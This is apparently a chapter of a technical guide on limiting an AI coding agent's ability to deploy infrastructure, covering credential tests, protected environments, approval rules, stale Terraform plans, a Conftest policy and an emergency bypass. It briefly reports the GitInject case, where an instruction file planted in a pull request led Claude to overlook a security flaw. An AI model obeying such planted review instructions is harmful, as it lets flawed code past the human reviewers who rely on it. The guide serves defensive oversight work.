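To test whether the agent could deploy, the team should replace it with a short script that makes the same deployment attempts every time. The script must run in the agent's container, with the same token and network rules. Asking the agent itself to deploy is a poor test, because a refusal shows only that the model declined that time.

The test should run in a copy of the repository that is connected to a separate cloud account containing one harmless queue. The copy needs its own trust policy because its subject will differ from shop-infra's.

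| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The script runs `aws sts get-caller-identity`, which asks AWS whose credentials it has | AWS finds no valid credentials |
| The script asks GitHub for an identity token and tries to use the production role | GitHub or AWS refuses |
| The script tries to push a commit and merge a pull request | GitHub refuses both |
| The script runs `terraform apply` to change the queue | The command fails, and the queue stays the same |
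| An engineer pushes a branch whose workflow uses the "production" environment | The job can't get the role |
| A deployer applies the same change to the queue through Atlantis | The queue changes |
| The production workflow runs from the main branch | The job gets the role |

The last two rows show that the earlier attempts failed because of the restrictions, not a typo in the script or the policy. The team should also run the script once with the firewall off, because a firewall that blocks every request could hide a credential that would work as soon as someone relaxed the network rules.

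## Approving a deployment that an agent prepared

Shop-infra's agent no longer holds a credential that can deploy, so only a person can deploy its work. Twelve people can still do so by merging, because every merge starts a release.

### Four approvals

Suppose Priya asks the agent to add a second queue, which will hold orders that couldn't be processed. Before the queue exists, the change may need four approvals:

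| Approval | What it protects | Can it be automatic in shop-infra? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent start | The tools and secrets the agent can reach | Yes, for the 12 people with Write access |
| Letting the agent's push run workflows | The secrets in those workflows, and anything they deploy | Yes for tests without secrets, and for previews in a separate test account with no production data |
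| Accepting the code | The main branch | Perhaps for documentation |
| Releasing the deployment | The live system | Yes for previews, but not for production software |

GitHub uses similar labels for approving code, workflows and deployments, which makes the three easy to confuse. A reviewer accepts code by choosing "Approve". The button that starts workflows on Copilot's code is labeled "Approve and run workflows", and the one that releases a deployment is labeled "Approve and deploy", according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. An engineer may approve the code but not want it deployed until next week.

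Approving the agent's start is not a judgment of the quality of its work. It also doesn't make the run safer, because Isbarov and colleagues point out that granting the approval restores the exposure to hostile text. The agent can start automatically for trusted people only because its job holds no deployment credential.

In shop-infra, merging both accepts the code and releases it. The team can separate the two with a protected environment.

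### Protected environments on GitHub and GitLab

A workflow job that names a protected environment waits until someone approves it or it meets the environment's other conditions. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the job can't read the environment's secrets before a required approval. Shop-infra's production job can't request its cloud role while it waits, either. The team should set up its "production" environment as follows:

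- **Required reviewers: the `prod-deployers` team.** An administrator can list up to six people or teams, who need only Read access. One approval is enough, however many reviewers are on the list.
- **Self-review: not allowed.** This stops the person who started a deployment from approving it. GitHub added the option in October 2023. Until then, a required reviewer could always start a deployment and approve it alone, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023).
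- **Branches: only `main`, by name.** GitHub also offers "Protected branches only", but if no branch has a protection rule, that choice lets every branch deploy.
- **Administrators: only the three deployers.** By default, administrators can bypass the environment's rules. The team can turn this off, but it may need the bypass in an emergency.

With these settings, five identities can change production instead of 14: the three deployers, Atlantis' role and the production workflow's role. The other nine engineers can still merge, but the release then waits for a deployer to approve it.

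Shop-infra is private, so it needs GitHub Enterprise to require reviewers on an environment. On the cheaper Team plan, it could instead require a deployer's approval before any merge. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a rule that requires approvals from a named team when a pull request changes certain files, and shop-infra could apply that rule to every file. But any of the twelve could then merge the approved change at a bad moment, which would start the release immediately.

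GitLab has similar controls with different defaults, which GitLab's *Deployment approvals* sets out.

| Question | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person who started the deployment approve it? | Yes, if she is a reviewer, unless the team forbids it | No, unless the team allows it |
| How many approvals does it need? | One | As many as the team's rules require |
| What happens after approval? | The job starts, if it meets the other conditions | Someone must start the job by hand |
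| Who can override the reviewers? | Repository administrators, unless the team forbids it | A GitLab administrator can approve or reject any deployment |
| Which plan does a private project need? | Enterprise | Premium or Ultimate |

GitLab's extra manual step is useful when a reviewer approves on Friday but the team wants to release on Monday.

Neither platform's environment rules control Atlantis, which runs on its own server. Atlantis relies on its team allowlist and the apply requirements described earlier.

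### May the person who asked for the change approve it?

Someone other than Priya should approve her agent's changes to production. Priya knows what she wanted, and she can review the code without the bias of having written it. But if her request was wrong, she is likely to overlook the same mistake in the result. Someone who stole her account could also request a change and approve it without involving anyone else. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends for similar reasons that people not approve their own pull requests.

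When someone asks Copilot cloud agent to create a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that person's approval of it. The rule is less clear when Copilot changes somebody else's pull request. If Priya opens a pull request and Tomas, another deployer, asks Copilot to repair it, the documented rule may not cover Tomas, because he didn't ask Copilot to create the pull request. The team should test whether his approval counts.

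That rule doesn't cover shop-infra's agent, whose pull requests come from a bot account, so Priya's approval counts. GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the last person to push, but that doesn't exclude Priya if the bot pushed last.

Requiring two approvals from `prod-deployers` would solve this, because Priya could give only one of them. But shop-infra has only three deployers, so when one of them opens a pull request herself, both of the others would have to approve it, which may take days if one is on holiday. One required approval, with a written rule that the requester doesn't give it, may suit shop-infra better. The job that opens the pull request can add the requester's name to the description so that the deployers can follow the rule.

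The ban on self-review for deployments has a similar gap, because it applies to the person who started the deployment, not the person who called the agent. If Priya asked the agent for a change and approved its code, and a colleague merged it without reading it, the colleague would have started the deployment. Priya could then release it, even though she was the only person who had examined the change.

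### May an agent's review count?

Copilot's code reviews count toward the required approvals only if administrators allow it, which they can set for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. Every review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but that assessment doesn't count as an approval by itself.

Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub does this so people can test new instructions before merging them, but it also means a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. In the GitInject tests, an instruction file in a pull request caused Claude to overlook a security flaw. A bad instruction added by mistake could have the same effect.

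A Copilot approval might be enough for spelling corrections in shop-infra's documentation. For everything else, the team should require an approval from `prod-deployers`, whose members are all people. Copilot can still comment, and may find errors the deployers miss.

The agent also shouldn't be able to remove a person's objection. If Tomas requests changes, he normally has to approve the pull request before anyone can merge it, but anyone with Write access can dismiss his review. Since July 2026, rulesets have been able to limit which people, teams and apps may dismiss reviews, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026). Shop-infra should allow only the deployers to dismiss them.

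### Commits pushed after approval

Someone can push harmful code to a branch after an engineer has approved a harmless change on it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could do this just before the merge, and that faulty code could also get in by accident.

GitHub's remedy is a setting that dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the pull request's diff when someone approves it, and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. Since 2023, GitHub has also treated an approval as stale if the merge base (the last commit that the branch and its target have in common) changes, according to *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

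Teams that find it tiresome to approve again after every small correction can keep stale approvals and require only that someone other than the last pusher has approved the latest version. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complex pull requests, but considers dismissing stale approvals safer if a team worries about unapproved code. Shop-infra should dismiss them, because the weaker rule would let Priya approve the bot's last-minute push.

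If Atlantis requires `approved` and `mergeable`, dismissing an approval also blocks the apply. A hidden note in the pull-request thread can't replace the approval, because anyone who can comment could forge it. A status check can be a more reliable record, but anyone with Write access can set one unless the team specifies which app it must come from.

### Plans that go stale

Infrastructure can change while the code stays the same. Terraform detects some of these changes using two values in its state, the file that records what it manages. *Lineage* identifies a series of state files, and *serial* is a number that increases with each new version. According to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, both must match exactly when someone applies a saved plan.

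Suppose Atlantis saves Priya's plan when the Terraform state file's serial number is 118. A colleague then applies another change, which raises the serial to 119. Terraform rejects Priya's plan because it was made for serial 118. If the colleague had instead changed a queue by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial would still be 118, so the plan would pass this check.

After a refusal, the team needs a new plan, and someone has to read it. Terraform can't compare two plans directly. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, suggests printing both as text and comparing the files. The deployer can then focus on what changed, which helps if the plan is long.

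### One commit and one saved plan

The following invented timeline shows both protections. Automatic plans are off, GitHub dismisses stale approvals, and Atlantis requires `approved` and `mergeable`.

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent's pull request arrives with commit `4f2a91c` | No plan or approval yet |
| 10:04 | Tomas reads the code and comments "atlantis plan" | Atlantis saves a plan that adds one queue |
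| 10:10 | Tomas reads the plan and approves the pull request | The approval covers `4f2a91c` |
| 10:12 | A colleague asks the agent for clearer names, and commit `8c07de3` renames the orders queue | GitHub dismisses the approval |
| 10:13 | Priya, who hasn't seen the new commit, comments "atlantis apply" | Atlantis refuses |
| 10:15 | Tomas asks for a new plan | The plan deletes the orders queue and creates an empty one |
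| 10:17 | Tomas asks the agent to undo the renaming | No approval |
| 10:22 | Commit `b19e55a` restores the old name | No approval |
| 10:24 | Tomas asks for another plan | The plan adds one queue |
| 10:28 | Tomas reads the plan and approves again | The approval covers `b19e55a` |
| 10:29 | Priya comments "atlantis apply" | Atlantis applies the plan from 10:24 |

The final apply comes 16 minutes after Priya's first attempt. Without the dismissal at 10:12, the team would have had to rely on someone noticing the new commit.

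This setup ties the approval to a commit, but not completely to a plan. If Lena, the third deployer, asked for another plan at 10:28, Atlantis would replace the one Tomas had read, and his approval would still stand. Tomas should name the commit and the plan's totals in his approval, for example "`b19e55a`, 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". Priya can then check that the latest plan matches before she applies it.

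A workflow can tie the approval more closely to the changes it applies by planning and applying in the same run. One job makes the plan from a particular commit and saves it to a file. A second job waits at the "production" environment and applies that file after a deployer approves. According to HashiCorp, applying a saved plan performs exactly the actions it lists. The team would have to protect the file, because a Terraform plan can contain passwords and all forty people can read shop-infra.

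If an earlier merge is still waiting for release, approving the latest commit releases both changes. Before approving, the deployer should compare the new commit with the live version, not just read the latest pull request.

### A person for every change, or a written policy

The case for having a person approve every production change is that they may catch dangers that no one anticipated when writing the rules, such as a harmless-looking change that will interrupt tomorrow's sale. Approval also makes it clear who decided to go ahead if something goes wrong.

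The argument against having a person review every deployment is that there may be too many. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, an interviewer asked Marcelo Oliveira, a product executive at GitHub, what to do if an agent can open 2,000 pull requests overnight. At six minutes each, they would take one person 200 hours to read. Oliveira recommended ranking the proposed fixes by risk, grouping them, and expanding the process only when the evidence shows that it works. He was talking about security fixes, and GitHub sells the agent, but the reasoning also applies to deployments. Grouping is less suitable for infrastructure, because one deletion is easier to miss in a long plan.

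Behind this dispute is a worry about approval fatigue, in which people who approve too many requests stop reading them. Three vendor studies that Help Net Security reports are relevant, but none measures it:

- ArmorCode surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, and 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.
- In a survey by Flux, nearly half of respondents' organisations ran AI-generated code in production, and more than 80% had changed their development or release processes.
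- New Relic found that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical runtime problems as peer-reviewed code by engineers. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to the review.

Shop-infra can check its own records for signs of approval fatigue. If deployers regularly approve long plans within thirty seconds, they probably aren't reading them. The team could also occasionally submit a test plan that deletes something worthless and see whether anyone objects.

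Suppose shop-infra has 25 plans a week, and each takes six minutes to read. Reading them all takes 2.5 hours a week, or 50 minutes for each of the three deployers. If a policy approves 20 of them automatically, reading the other five takes 30 minutes. That saves two hours a week, which hardly justifies much risk. At ten times the volume, the deployers would spend 25 hours a week reading plans, and a policy would be hard to avoid.

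The team could write the policy now but keep reading every plan for eight weeks. Even if the 160 plans it would have passed were all harmless, the true share of harmful plans could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 19 a year. The policy should therefore pass only changes that are easy to reverse. Once it is in use, a deployer could spend 12 minutes a week reading two of the passed plans, chosen at random.

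### A sample policy

Atlantis can check each plan with Conftest, a program that tests files against written rules. This sample follows the approach in Atlantis' *Conftest Policy Checking*, but the rules are adapted for shop-infra. They fail any plan that deletes something or changes one of the listed permission settings:

```rego
package main

import rego.v1

permission_types := {
  "aws_iam_policy",
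  "aws_iam_role",
  "aws_iam_role_policy",
  "aws_iam_role_policy_attachment",
  "aws_sqs_queue_policy",
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type in permission_types
  some action in r.change.actions
  action in {"create", "update"}
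  msg := sprintf("%s would change permissions", [r.address])
}
```

The first rule also catches replacements, such as the renamed orders queue, because Terraform lists them as a deletion and a creation.

If a plan fails a policy check, Atlantis blocks the apply until someone corrects the code or a policy owner approves the exception. This works only if the apply requirements also include `mergeable`. The three deployers should be the policy owners, with `prevent_self_approve` turned on so that the pull request's author can't approve the exception. If the agent is the author, that setting doesn't stop the person who called the agent from approving the exception.

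Policy approval is separate from pull request approval. When a plan passes the policy checks, a colleague still reviews the code and a deployer still comments "atlantis apply", but nobody has to study the plan.

The policy has several blind spots:

- **Permissions elsewhere.** An `aws_sqs_queue` resource can contain its own access policy, and the sample doesn't check it. A safer policy would pass only listed types of change and send everything else to a person.
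- **Harmful updates.** Reducing how long a queue keeps its messages can erase waiting orders without deleting the queue.
- **Programs that run during the apply.** The sample reads the list of resource changes, which doesn't show `local-exec` commands.
- **Values that aren't known yet.** Terraform can't determine some values until the apply. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* gives an example in which the plan listed two changes but the apply made only one.

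The team allowlist must give the deployers `policy_check` and `approve_policies` as well as `plan` and `apply`. The team should keep `policy_check` out of `allowed_overrides`, or a pull request might be able to turn the check off in `atlantis.yaml`.

By default, a new plan cancels earlier policy approvals. Atlantis can keep them if the new plan produces no new failure messages. But shop-infra shouldn't use this option, because the message "would change permissions" is the same whether a change lets one colleague or the whole internet read a queue.

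Teams that use another checking tool with Atlantis should test how it reports problems. According to a preview version of Atlantis' *Custom policy checks*, Atlantis decides whether a custom check passed by searching its output for "fail". If a tool prints "denied" instead, Atlantis could treat the check as passed and not block the deployment.

According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, teams on the Ultimate tier can require extra approval when a security scanner finds a problem. These rules apply to merge requests, so they don't replace a check on the infrastructure plan.

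### An emergency path

At 3:00 a.m., the shop stops accepting orders and only Lena is awake. She merges a fix, but she can't approve her own deployment. Unless the approval rule has an exception for emergencies, she has to wake a colleague or leave the shop closed.

Lena is an administrator, so she can bypass the rule while the production job is waiting. On GitHub, she opens the run, clicks "Start all waiting jobs", selects the environment, enters a reason and confirms. But someone who stole a deployer's account could do the same, so shop-infra should turn the bypass off if it always has two deployers on call.

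The bypass has no effect on Atlantis. For urgent infrastructure changes, the team could create a separate cloud role that only the deployers can use, with an alert sent to all three of them whenever someone uses it. After using the role, Lena would have to add her change to the code, or the next apply could undo it. The agent must not have access to this role or to an administrator's token.

Each use should leave a record that a colleague can check in the morning:

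```
Who:       Lena
When:      14 May, 3:12 to 3:31
Why:       The shop had stopped accepting orders
Commit:    c20d7fe
Skipped:   Approval by a second deployer
Reviewer:  Tomas, 14 May
```

Tomas should read the change as carefully as he would have before the release. If such records appear every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow, and the team should speed it up before people get used to bypassing it.
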